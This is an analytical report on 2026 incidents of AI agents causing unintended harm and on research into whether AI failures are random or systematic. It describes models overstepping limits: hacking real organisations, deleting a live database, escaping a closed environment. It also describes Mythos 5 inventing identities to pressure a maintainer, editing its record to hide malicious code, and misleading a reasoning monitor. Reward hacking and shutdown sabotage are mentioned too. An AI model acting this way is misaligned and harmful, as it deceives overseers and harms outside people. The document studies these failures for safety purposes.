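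Anthropic did not find a single root cause, but a training decision may have contributed. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5. Training for one included tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and rewarded the model on them only for accepting failure. Employees found the other version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake, and says it probably made the model less well behaved. A copy trained on more such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the final Mythos 5.

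The false belief also misled an AI monitor that read Mythos 5's written reasoning. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning convinced it that everything was simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half. Such monitors work well when a model openly describes a plan to cheat, as OpenAI's models did, but can fail when the model argues that it is doing nothing wrong.

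All of these experiments come from Anthropic, which made the models. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, but METR does not appear to have published its findings as of early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a METR review from October, is separate from that investigation and relied solely on the risk report.

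### British tests with internet access switched on

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in the same month, but its agents' internet access was deliberate. AISI's *Incident Report* says it gave them access so that they could download tools, and that it switched off the developers' safeguards. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times on two simulated networks, using seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations.

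Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had been equally prone to such actions, Mythos 5 would have accounted for at least nine of the ten runs with such actions less than 2% of the time. However, the runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

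In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

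The set-up contributed here too. Some prompts contained errors that led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But agents also interfered with outsiders in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended, so an impossible task can't be the whole explanation.

AISI could not say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. A follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it targeted were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that the attack would harm real people, so a false belief that they were simulated can't fully explain the attacks. The researchers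 found similar but less marked results in models from other developers.

Outside experts disagree about how to describe such behavior. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute as saying, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks". Mitchell worries that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, replies in effect that developers have enormous financial reasons to prevent this behavior and still can't. Mitchell's point explains why the agents attacked something, but not why Mythos 5 overstepped so much more often than other models with the same instructions.

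### Whether newer models judge better

In July, Anthropic noted that only the most recent of the three models had stopped when it recognized that its target was real, which was consistent with more advanced models behaving better. But in the replays the same model usually carried on, which weakened that evidence. Anthropic then built simulated tests for a wider range of models. One recreated the hacking tasks but had no solution within the permitted scope. Another gave models ordinary coding work that they could not finish without probing or breaking out of a closed environment. The table lists the models roughly from oldest to newest.

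| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking task | Runs with an attempt to break out during coding work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The coding results show a clear improvement. In the hacking task, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 but no better than Opus 4.6 or 4.7, so much of the apparent progress is a recovery from Mythos 5's unusually bad results. The measured rates of bad behavior are probably too high, because an automated tester tried to provoke it. The newer models did less well in one set of replays, which started from the moment the research model had recognized a real company. Mythos 5.1 stopped in about 14% of these replays and Opus 5 in none.

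Progress on checkable tasks is easier to establish. In June, METR (2026) found that Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, but that in an open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success and which information to focus on. In November, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks.

The newer models behave better in some cases, but the reason is also unclear. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause is better training or awareness of being tested. A model that suspects a test may be more careful because someone is watching, or more reckless because nothing is real. In Anthropic's hacking task, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating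 that their surroundings were simulated, but Mythos 5 had mistakenly said the same about the real internet.

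## Experiments on whether AI errors are random or systematic

When Anthropic replayed its models' break-ins from the same starting point, a model attacked the real company in some replays and left it alone in others. Developers need different precautions against an AI that fails in a new way each time than against one that always makes the same mistake. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues tried to measure which kind of failure becomes more common as AI models improve and take on harder tasks. The study, from an Anthropic fellowship program, concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Critics dispute both the measure and the conclusion.

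### How the study measured randomness

The study divides error into two parts. Bias is the distance between a system's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their own average. If error means the average squared distance from the correct answer, then

error = bias² + variance

Error incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / error

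It runs from 0, for a system that always makes the same mistake, to 1, for a system whose mistakes have no consistent direction. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 0:

| The system answers | Average answer | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 or −2, equally often | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 or 3, equally often | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

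If the correct answer is 0, a system that always outputs 2 and one that alternates between 2 and −2 are equally inaccurate, but only the first errs in a predictable direction.

The same idea works for programming tasks if a passed test counts as 1 and a failed test as 0. If a model passes a test in 24 of 30 runs, its average score is 0.8. The bias squared is 0.2², or 0.04, and the variance is 0.16. The incoherence is therefore 0.16 / 0.20, or 0.8. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers mainly used a related formula that compares probabilities.

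The researchers tested leading reasoning models of mid-2025, which write out their working before they answer: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3. The tasks included hard science questions (GPQA), general exam questions (MMLU), 500 repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and a safety questionnaire, with questions such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 attempts at each question or task.

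### Longer reasoning, larger models and pooled answers

In every task and for every leading model, errors became more incoherent as the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding. Some of the increase reflects difficulty, since models reason longer on harder questions and get more of them wrong. To account for that, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question that used more or less reasoning than usual. On the science questions, the longer attempts were nearly as accurate as the shorter ones but much more incoherent. The software repairs showed the same pattern.

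Incoherence can rise while accuracy stays the same. A model that always passes one of two tests and always fails the other has an accuracy of 50% and an incoherence of 0. If it instead passes each test half the time, its accuracy still averages 50%, but its incoherence is 0.5.

A model may reason for longer on some attempts because it is already confused, so the finding doesn't show that long reasoning causes the inconsistency. The researchers came closer to testing the effect of reasoning when they used the models' settings to allow more of it. Accuracy improved, and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

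On easy exam questions, larger models' errors were less incoherent. On the hardest fifth of questions, incoherence tended to rise with model size for Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, but not for Meta's Llama 3. The researchers concluded that making models larger is unlikely to remove incoherence by itself.

Pooling several answers reduced incoherence. The researchers took 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As expected from theory, the variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, and the bias stayed the same. For the system that answers 1 or 3, groups of 32 would cut the variance from 1 to about 0.03 and the incoherence from 0.2 to less than 0.01. The pooled answer would still be close to 2, because pooling removes only the random part of an error. Pooling also requires a task that can start again from the same point, which rules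 out irreversible actions such as deleting a live database.

### Small models trained to imitate an optimizer

The study also tested very small models on a task with an exactly defined goal. The researchers wrote an optimizer, a procedure that improves something step by step. It moved toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface, and they recorded 20,000 of its paths, each 4,096 steps long. They then trained the models to predict the optimizer's next step from its current position. The models had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and produced each step as a string of digits, much as a language model produces text.

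Next, the researchers let each model follow its own predictions for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. A small mistake changed the position from which the model predicted its next step, so mistakes could build up. Bias measured how far the average endpoint lay from the bottom of the bowl, and variance measured how widely the endpoints scattered. As models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, so the remaining error was more incoherent. Hägele and colleagues infer that a model learns the right objective before it learns to pursue it reliably over many steps.

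*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an online critique published soon after the study, objects that a small model's bias in this experiment comes from poor prediction, not from a preference for somewhere other than the bottom of the bowl. The objection is strong because every model learned from an optimizer with the correct goal. The variance in this experiment also has a different source than in the others. The small models' outputs contained no randomness, so the scatter came from the different starting points rather than from repeated attempts at one problem.

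The paper also includes a 2023 survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey records the impressions of 11 people, and the critique calls it "unserious" to present it beside the experiments.

### The forecast of industrial accidents

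Hägele and colleagues expect more capable AIs to take on longer tasks, and therefore to fail in less consistent ways. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. The meltdown could do as much harm as one the AI had caused deliberately.

They give two general reasons to expect this. First, random mistakes accumulate over a long sequence of actions unless something corrects them, and many real-world actions can't be undone. Second, very few of all possible systems steadily pursue one fixed objective, so an AI won't do so without considerable effort from its developers. According to the critique, very few possible systems write grammatical English either, yet training produces models that do. AI companies are also putting considerable effort into models that can work reliably toward a distant result.

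Hägele and colleagues attach a warning to their forecast. They divide bias into error from missing the training goal and error from a training goal that differs from what the developers wanted. Suppose the developers want the answer 0 but their training rewards the answer 2. As the system improves, it will settle on 2, and its remaining error will be entirely systematic, with an incoherence of 0. The researchers believe their own tasks had no serious mismatch of this kind. They worry that a serious mismatch would come to account for most of the error, because better models reduce the other parts, so they recommend more research on reward hacking and badly specified goals.

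For a lopsided AI, the warning matters more than the forecast, because training on checkable results can reward trespassing as much as honest work. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents kept up a shared attack on Hugging Face for days, which fits the warning better than the example of the distracted plant operator.

### Whether wrong answers reveal anything about goals

The forecast assumes that an AI's mistakes on tests resemble its mistakes in choosing what to pursue. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question every time probably has a false belief about chemistry, while one whose answers vary is probably guessing. But neither pattern shows whether the model would pursue a goal of its own. Hägele and colleagues partly concede this, saying that their need for questions with definite correct answers limits what they can conclude about open-ended or hidden goals.

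The critique also argues that the paper almost ignores scheming. The formula can account for scheming, because an AI that repeatedly caused the same unwanted result would have a high bias. But a scheming AI that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would show no error for the researchers to divide up.

Even outside tests, the incoherence measure can mislead about harmful behavior. If each run either ends in an attack or doesn't, the formula used for the programming tests gives an incoherence of 1 minus the attack rate. Claude Opus 4.7's attack rate of about 69% in Anthropic's replays would give about 0.31. An AI that attacked in 5% of runs would score 0.95, close to completely random, even if it had the same motive each time and was waiting for a good opportunity. A high score for a rare failure is therefore weak evidence that the failure was an accident.

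The safety questionnaire came closer to measuring the models' goals, and their answers to it also generally varied more when they reasoned for longer. In an example the researchers chose for its extreme variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about being disconnected on almost every attempt. It may have had no settled attitude to disconnection, or the question may have been unclear, or neither answer may have fitted.

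### How a better model can score as more incoherent

Error incoherence describes the make-up of a system's error, not its amount. The critique gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which is rarely wrong but has an incoherence of almost 1. A broken program that gives the same answer to every question scores 0. The study's revised summary acknowledges this and explains that the measure is meant to show what errors look like, regardless of how many there are. People deciding whether an AI is safe to use need to know both the make-up and the amount of its error.

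Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a further problem with the multiple-choice results. The study's formula uses a kind of average that is determined almost entirely by the model's most common answer. If that answer is correct, the bias disappears and the formula treats every mistake as random. When Graham and colleagues ran invented answers through the study's own code, a model that was right eight times out of nine got the maximum incoherence of 1, while one that gave the same wrong answer eight times out of nine got 0.125.

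Over a whole test, they show, the score is roughly

incoherence ≈ answers that differ from the model's usual answer / wrong answers

Suppose two models answer 100 questions ten times each. The weaker model gives the same wrong answer every time to 50 questions and is right eight times out of ten on the rest. It departs from its usual answer 100 times and is wrong 600 times, so its incoherence is 100/600, or about 0.17. The stronger model gives the same wrong answer every time to only 10 questions and is right nine times out of ten on the other 90. It departs from its usual answer 90 times and is wrong 190 times, so its incoherence is 90/190, or about 0.47. The stronger model is more accurate and more consistent, but its incoherence is almost three times as high.

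Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original data, including how often two answers to the same question disagree and how often a model fails a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of the exam questions, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of the three families, and the science questions gave the same result. This removes most of the support for the claim that larger models are less consistent on hard multiple-choice questions.

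The finding about longer reasoning holds up better, because the score rose as reasoning got longer even though accuracy fell, which on its own would tend to lower the score. But a model that guesses evenly among three options scores 0.94 with the study's code, so part of the rise may only mean that models guess more on questions that are too hard for them.

### What the authors conceded

The critique argues that the paper emphasized the results that suited its story. The abstract says larger models were more incoherent "in several settings", but in most comparisons by size, incoherence stayed the same or fell. For Gemma 3, it fell with size in four of the five groups of exam questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. The critique also objects that readers will take "incoherent" in its ordinary sense of muddled and ineffective, although the study measured something much narrower.

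One of the study's authors, replying to *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, agreed that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. The author also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The team then revised both texts, which now mostly use the term "error incoherence". The revised summary reports an inconsistent relationship between a model's intelligence and its incoherence, and calls the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures instead of "evidence".

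The revised paper still predicts that advanced AI systems will probably fail in ways that don't correspond to any stable goal. This prediction goes beyond what the experiments on exam questions, software repairs and tiny models showed.

### Different failures with the same score

Agents can have the same incoherence for different reasons. One may read an instruction early in a long task and lose track of it, so whether it obeys depends on chance. Another may guess at a fact it needs instead of looking it up. A third may have all the relevant information but weigh it differently from one run to the next. Repeating the instruction just before the decision would help the first agent, and making it easy to ask questions would help the second, but neither would help the third much. In Anthropic's replays of Claude Mythos 5, a reminder to stay in scope worked much better when the model had only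 just read it, which suggests that losing track is a real problem.

Some variation in a model's answers isn't a failure. Graham and colleagues point out that even a perfectly consistent agent may give different answers to the same question if the question is ambiguous or the agent doesn't care which option it picks. They cite experiments in which models sabotaged a script that would have shut them down. The sabotage, which looked like self-preservation, largely disappeared once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task.

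Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, warns that a system can pass its initial checks and then move steadily away from the truth, for instance after updates, while its answers still agree with each other. Kinne calls this epistemic drift and argues that regulators who rely on measures of consistency would miss it. Kinne founded a company with a method for detecting such drift, and so has a commercial interest in the argument. In the study's terms, drift is a growing bias, and the formula would measure it if somebody kept an up-to-date set of correct answers. Many organizations that use AI have no such set, so the objection applies more to how people might use the measure than to the measure itself.

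### Evidence from the models of 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the whole study with the leading models of late 2026. The closest test of consistency in recent models is by Graham and colleagues, who put each of 175 questions 20 times to 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Opus 5 and Fable 5. They chose short, clear questions that had either high stakes or an obvious good answer, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. Another AI model grouped the answers to each question into positions, counting two positions as different only if no one could sincerely hold both. The models averaged only 1.06 positions per question. But most answered without extended reasoning, and none had to carry out a long task, which is where Hägele and colleagues found the most incoherence.

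Models trained on a narrow bad habit contradicted themselves much more on the same test. When Graham and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to identify itself 20 times, its answers were all compatible. A version trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities. That version had also become worse at mathematics, which may explain some of the difference. Mixing ordinary examples into the training restored consistency in models trained on politically slanted economics answers. Narrow training may therefore make an AI's behavior more erratic, though these models learned from example answers, not through reinforcement learning on checkable results.

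For long tasks, the evidence is closer to the accident picture. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examines a test in which agents use software tools. In 22.5% of model-task pairs, the model succeeded on some runs and failed on others. The paper finds that poor tool choices compound gradually during a run, and compares this with the sociologist Charles Perrow's account of how accidents develop. But in the other 77.5% of pairs, the model either always succeeded or always failed.

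More capable agents may also behave more consistently. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), four models attempted 50 programming tasks five times each. Claude's behavior varied least between runs, followed by GPT-5, Gemini and Llama. The order was the same on a very different question-answering test. On a set of ten tasks, Claude solved 58%, GPT-5 32% and Llama 4%.

Studies disagree about whether reasoning makes models more consistent, partly because they measure different things. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested whether models' preferences keep a sensible order as an option improves. The smallest version of GPT-5.4 did so 58.2% of the time with reasoning switched on, while the standard version did so 41.3% of the time without it. Larger models did not reliably do better. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) found that, among agents that failed a test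 of patience, those whose explanations contained the most reasoning contradicted themselves in 1.89% of cases, compared with 0.43% for those with the least. The relationship was very weak, and most of the models were old or small.

Other experiments found that many errors repeat. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) had models follow a winding path in an image and list eight colors in order. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong list between 41.7% and 74.3% of the time, depending on the model. Eight different colors can be ordered in 40,320 ways, so random mistakes would seldom match. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) varied the numbers in mathematics problems and found that failures clustered on a few values.

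A misleading detail can also lead many models to reason incorrectly. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on tasks from a graduate economics exam. Adding an irrelevant detail cut the share of answers with correct reasoning from about 58% to 46%, but the explanations remained just as coherent. A person who judged the answers by how well they were argued would have had little warning of the errors.

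Real incidents are harder to classify than test answers because they happen only once. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects reports of possible scheming, notes that an agent that deletes files without being asked may be pursuing a different aim or may just have misunderstood. Its method treats doubtful cases as ordinary errors, though the paper expects this assumption to become less plausible as models get better at understanding complex tasks. The assumption would stay plausible for longer with an AI whose judgment lags behind its technical skill, since a system that writes expert exploits could still misunderstand what it has permission to attack. Its technical skill would then be a poor guide to whether the damage was deliberate.

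## What the cases have in common, and which catastrophes they make plausible

The table compares nine of the cases. The molecule generator and the espionage campaign did largely what the people directing them wanted. In most of the others, at least part of the harm was unintended.

| Case | Who chose the aim | What limited the scope | How fast harm spread | Who could stop it | Could people undo it? |
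|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Morris | A check for existing copies, which one copy in seven ignored | Across major research centers overnight | Administrators, one machine at a time | Yes, except for lost time |
| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | Its makers, probably governments | A check for the target's equipment | Slowly, over more than a year | Whoever found it on a machine | Iran could replace broken centrifuges |
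| NotPetya, 2017 | Russian officers, according to US prosecutors | Almost nothing inside a connected network | From Ukraine to a Pennsylvania hospital group in about two hours | Each victim, by shutting systems down | Only from backups |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Customers, whose orders Knight had to fill | A $2 million limit with no connection to the router | About $10 million a minute | Knight's staff, by disconnecting the router | No |
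| PocketOS, 2026 | The company, though the agent chose the deletion | Written rules that nothing enforced | Nine seconds | Nobody in time | Yes, the host recovered the data |
| Molecule generator, reported in 2022 | The researchers | A score that the researchers had reversed | No harm, but 40,000 candidates in under six hours | The researchers | There was nothing to undo |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | The hackers | The hackers' approvals | Hours for each break-in | The hackers, or Anthropic by banning accounts | No, the hackers had the data |
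| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | OpenAI, though the agents chose the attack | Instructions they disregarded and a closed environment they escaped | Four days from reaching the internet to administrator access | Hugging Face and OpenAI, once they noticed | Partly, but the agents had read private data |
| Anthropic's models, 2026 | Anthropic | Neither the prompt nor the network set a working limit | 15 systems in about an hour in one incident | Anthropic, or the model itself in one run | Partly, but the models had copied private data |

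### The shared pattern and its exceptions

People chose the overall aim in all nine cases. Most of the unintended damage came from smaller decisions about which machines to enter, what to delete or when to stop. The software either made those decisions badly or had no way to make them.

Most of the limits failed because nobody had set a firm maximum or enforced one in the software. It is harder to judge how clearly OpenAI set its limits. The outside investigators describe the instructions, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's own report leaves out the exact prompt.

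At PocketOS and Knight, the harm happened faster than people could respond. But Stuxnet circulated for more than a year before anyone reported it, and OpenAI's agents were active for days. In those slower cases, people had time to respond but didn't know that anything was wrong.

The pattern has important exceptions. Stuxnet's check on its target worked, so it did little harm to most of the computers it reached by accident. OpenAI's agents knew that attacking Hugging Face was unauthorized, so they didn't misunderstand their limits. One of Anthropic's models stopped on its own when it recognized a real company, but it rarely stopped when Anthropic replayed the run.

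These cases are also a biased sample, because people investigate software that has gone wrong. Anthropic's first review found six break-ins in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That is not a reliable rate for AI agents in general, because the tests told the models to attack something and many of the runs may have had no open connection. The count was also incomplete, because Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant runs and, as it later explained, the agent missed a set of them.

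### How far the cases fall short of a global catastrophe

None of the cases was a global catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses "catastrophic risk" for harm on the scale of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. NotPetya, the most expensive case, cost an estimated $10 billion, or roughly 0.01% of the world's economic output in 2017.

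A worldwide disaster might still be temporary. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish disasters from three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse of civilization that can't be reversed, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. If p is the chance of a worldwide disaster and Q is the chance of avoiding all three outcomes once it has happened, the chance of a disaster that ends in one of them is

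p × (1 − Q)

If p were 10% and Q were 99%, the result would be 0.1%. These numbers are only an illustration, and Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate either quantity. They separately count the possibility that people gradually lose their influence without any disaster. The nine cases provide almost no evidence about Q, because in each the society around the victims kept working and could help them recover.

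### Misuse, misalignment and mistakes

The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sorts the risks of advanced AI into four groups, partly by who intends or knows about the harm. In misuse, a person tells the AI to do something harmful. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the AI doesn't know that its actions will cause harm. Structural risks are harms that arise from the interaction of many people or systems, with no single one at fault.

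Some of the cases are easy to classify. The espionage campaign was misuse, the deletion at PocketOS was a mistake, and the attack on Hugging Face was misalignment. A harder case is Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious program because it had persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. That false belief suggests a mistake, but Shah and colleagues define a mistake as a short sequence of outputs, and Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions. They also define "knowingly" very broadly, to include a bias learned in training, so Mythos 5's biased reasoning might count as misalignment.

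The classification matters because Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their plan, expecting them to cause severe harm much less often than misuse or misalignment. They argue that a mistake involves no adversary, so ordinary safety engineering such as testing works well against it. Such practices have already made human mistakes extremely unlikely to cause harm on that scale. Knight's accident supports their argument, since one connected limit would have stopped the trading in about a second.

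The argument is weaker for a lopsided AI. Safety engineering usually assumes that a faulty part won't look for a way around the barrier that contains it. A persistent agent with a false belief may look for one, as Mythos 5 did for more than a thousand actions. Shah and colleagues also recommend improving the AI's capabilities to reduce mistakes. If training improves only the AI's checkable skills, the AI could misjudge scope as often as before and do more damage each time. Their other suggestions fit a lopsided AI better: keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, checking its actions before they take effect, and introducing it in stages.

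Chin treats intent and competence as separate questions. An AI can be dangerous because it succeeds at something people don't want, or because it fails at something they do want. A lopsided AI can do both in the same task. Mythos 5 published the program without understanding where it was publishing it. A developer who tested only its hacking skill would have missed that lack of understanding.

### Whether long plans protect people

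Some catastrophes would take a long plan, and an AI with poor judgment might be expected to fail somewhere along the way. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and the AI succeeds at each step 80% of the time. Its chance of completing the plan is

0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012

or about 1%. But this allows only one try at each step. With three tries, a step fails only if every try fails, which happens 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the time. The chance of completing the plan is then

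(1 − 0.2³)²⁰ = 0.992²⁰ ≈ 0.85

or about 85%.

Retries help this much only if the AI notices its failures, defenders don't react in time, and the attempts are independent. Trying again doesn't help if the AI makes the same mistake every time. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each matters.

| Assumptions for a 20-step plan | Chance of completing it |
|---|---|
| One try per step | 1% |
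| Three tries per step | 85% |
| Three tries, but the AI misses half of its failures, and a missed failure ruins the plan | 9% |
| Three tries, but each failure has a 20% chance of leading defenders to end the plan | 35% |
| Three tries, but each step has a 10% chance of being one the AI always gets wrong | 12% |
| Three tries at 15 checkable steps, and one try at five that need judgment | 29% |
| The same, but people make the five judgments and are right 95% of the time | 69% |

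The attack on Hugging Face shows how well retries can work. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions there failed, but together they gradually opened a way in. Hugging Face said that AI agents let an attacker test more paths and replace the failed ones faster.

Mythos 5 also got past several obstacles before it published its program. According to Anthropic, it needed an email address to open an account, and a phone number to get the email address. It looked for a free phone number, then for money to buy one, and found neither. It then went back to looking for an email provider, found a free one that worked, and opened the account. Each failure was obvious, because a website either accepts a registration or doesn't. The model got no comparable feedback on its mistaken belief that the internet was simulated, and it never corrected that error.

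Running many copies has a similar effect to retrying. If 700 agents each tried the 20-step plan once, with a 1.2% chance of success, we would expect about eight to complete it. But copies of one model share its blind spots, and 700 attempts give defenders far more chances to notice the plan. The length of a plan protects people best when many of the steps need judgment that nobody supplies, or when a single failure is enough to expose the plan.

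### Runaway spread through shared software

A self-copying program needs hardly any judgment once it is running. The Morris worm spread regardless of who owned the computers it entered, and NotPetya would damage a hospital in Pennsylvania as readily as a Ukrainian tax office. The important judgments come before release, when somebody has to estimate how far the program will spread and decide how to stop it. Poor judgment makes this kind of catastrophe more likely, because a program can cause a worldwide outage that nobody planned.

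Earlier worms could enter only systems in which their creators had found a flaw. Ohio State University escaped the Morris worm because it used other kinds of computers. An AI that wrote a new exploit for each kind of system it met would not have this limit. OpenAI reports that its agents used two previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software on a single day. The hundreds of agents in the PaperCut campaign of 2026 broke into far more organizations, but all through the same program. exploit_agent, which Google discovered, came closest to combining new exploits with wide reach, though it relied on flaws that software makers had already fixed.

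Damage can also spread through shared software. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that organizations using the same models, data or infrastructure may share weaknesses. When Mythos 5 published its program on PyPI, one of the systems that ran it belonged to a company the model had no information about. That program was new and had no real users. A malicious update to a popular program would have reached many more people, as the altered Ukrainian tax software did in 2017. In the British tests, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real project, but a maintainer rejected it.

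In none of these cases did an AI keep spreading while defenders worldwide tried to stop it. A leading model needs far more computing power than most infected machines have, so it would probably have to direct the attack from a data center, where the owner could cut it off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence published in February, found that models could not reliably complete key steps of copying themselves to new hardware, such as passing the identity checks for renting computers. PyPI's security systems removed Mythos 5's program after about an hour. An outbreak could still do enormous damage before defenders contained it, especially if it destroyed both data and backups.

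### Failures of infrastructure or markets

An AI can cause an outage or a market crash without a plan if it is connected to something important and has no effective limit on its actions. Knight's router had no understanding of markets. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a narrow ability can have large consequences when it works through a powerful interface. Their paper is a conceptual analysis without data of its own, but the accident at PocketOS fits their argument well. The agent could delete the live database because it found an access token that allowed deletions. With read-only access, the same model could have made the same wrong guess without deleting anything.

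The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three features of an AI's surroundings that affect how much harm it can do: how critical the connected systems are, what resources the AI can reach, and which actions it has permission to take. People decide all three, so their judgment about what to connect matters most for this kind of catastrophe.

It is less clear that one such failure could spread to a whole country or financial system. Knight's trading moved some prices sharply, but the market as a whole kept working. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI that overloads a power line and causes an outage because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Grid operators are familiar with single outages of that kind and know how to restore power.

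The danger grows if many operators use the same model. Suppose each of ten grid operators has a 1% chance of making a certain error during a heatwave. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten make it is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. But if all ten rely on one model that always makes this error under conditions that have a 1% chance of occurring, the chance is 1%. Experiments show AI models repeating the same wrong answers on laboratory tasks, but they didn't test decisions about a power grid.

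Chin links such failures to Perrow's theory of accidents, in which small faults combine unpredictably in systems whose parts depend closely on one another. The theory suggests that testing each AI separately would not be enough. But an outage becomes a global catastrophe only if it is very widespread and people can't restore service for a long time. None of the cases shows an AI's error preventing recovery on that scale. At Knight, people briefly made the fault worse by trying to fix it, but they could still disconnect the router.

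### A deliberate attack with an aim supplied by people

People can supply much of the judgment that a lopsided AI lacks. They can choose the target and the timing, decide which risks to accept, and check whether the AI's claims make sense. In the arithmetic above, having people make five of the decisions raised the chance of completing the plan from 29% to 69%. A catastrophe that people direct with the AI's help therefore depends less on improvements in the AI's judgment than an AI takeover does.

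The attacks of 2025 and 2026 also showed that some human judgments are unnecessary. The PaperCut agents broke into hundreds of organizations without a person approving each one, and inexperienced operators found possible new software flaws with an AI's help. NotPetya had already shown that destroying data requires very little knowledge of the victim. Combining that kind of damage with the reach of the newer campaigns would require no major new AI ability. None of the cases is an attack of this kind. Most of the AI-run campaigns sought access or information, and their operators showed no sign of wanting to destroy anything.

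Disabling computers would not usually be enough to cause mass deaths. Attackers would also need to use their access to cause physical harm, which may take detailed knowledge of a particular plant, as Stuxnet did. A chemical or biological weapon requires laboratory work. Nobody made the molecules on the generator's list, and Chin noted in September 2025 that there were no credible claims of AI models suggesting previously unknown routes to biological weapons. AI has improved a lot since then, but physical tests are still much slower than software tests.

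People who use a lopsided AI to carry out an attack also can't count on it to stay within the limits they set. The PaperCut agents entered organizations in countries their operator had told them to avoid. Somebody might plan a limited attack on one rival and cause a much wider one.

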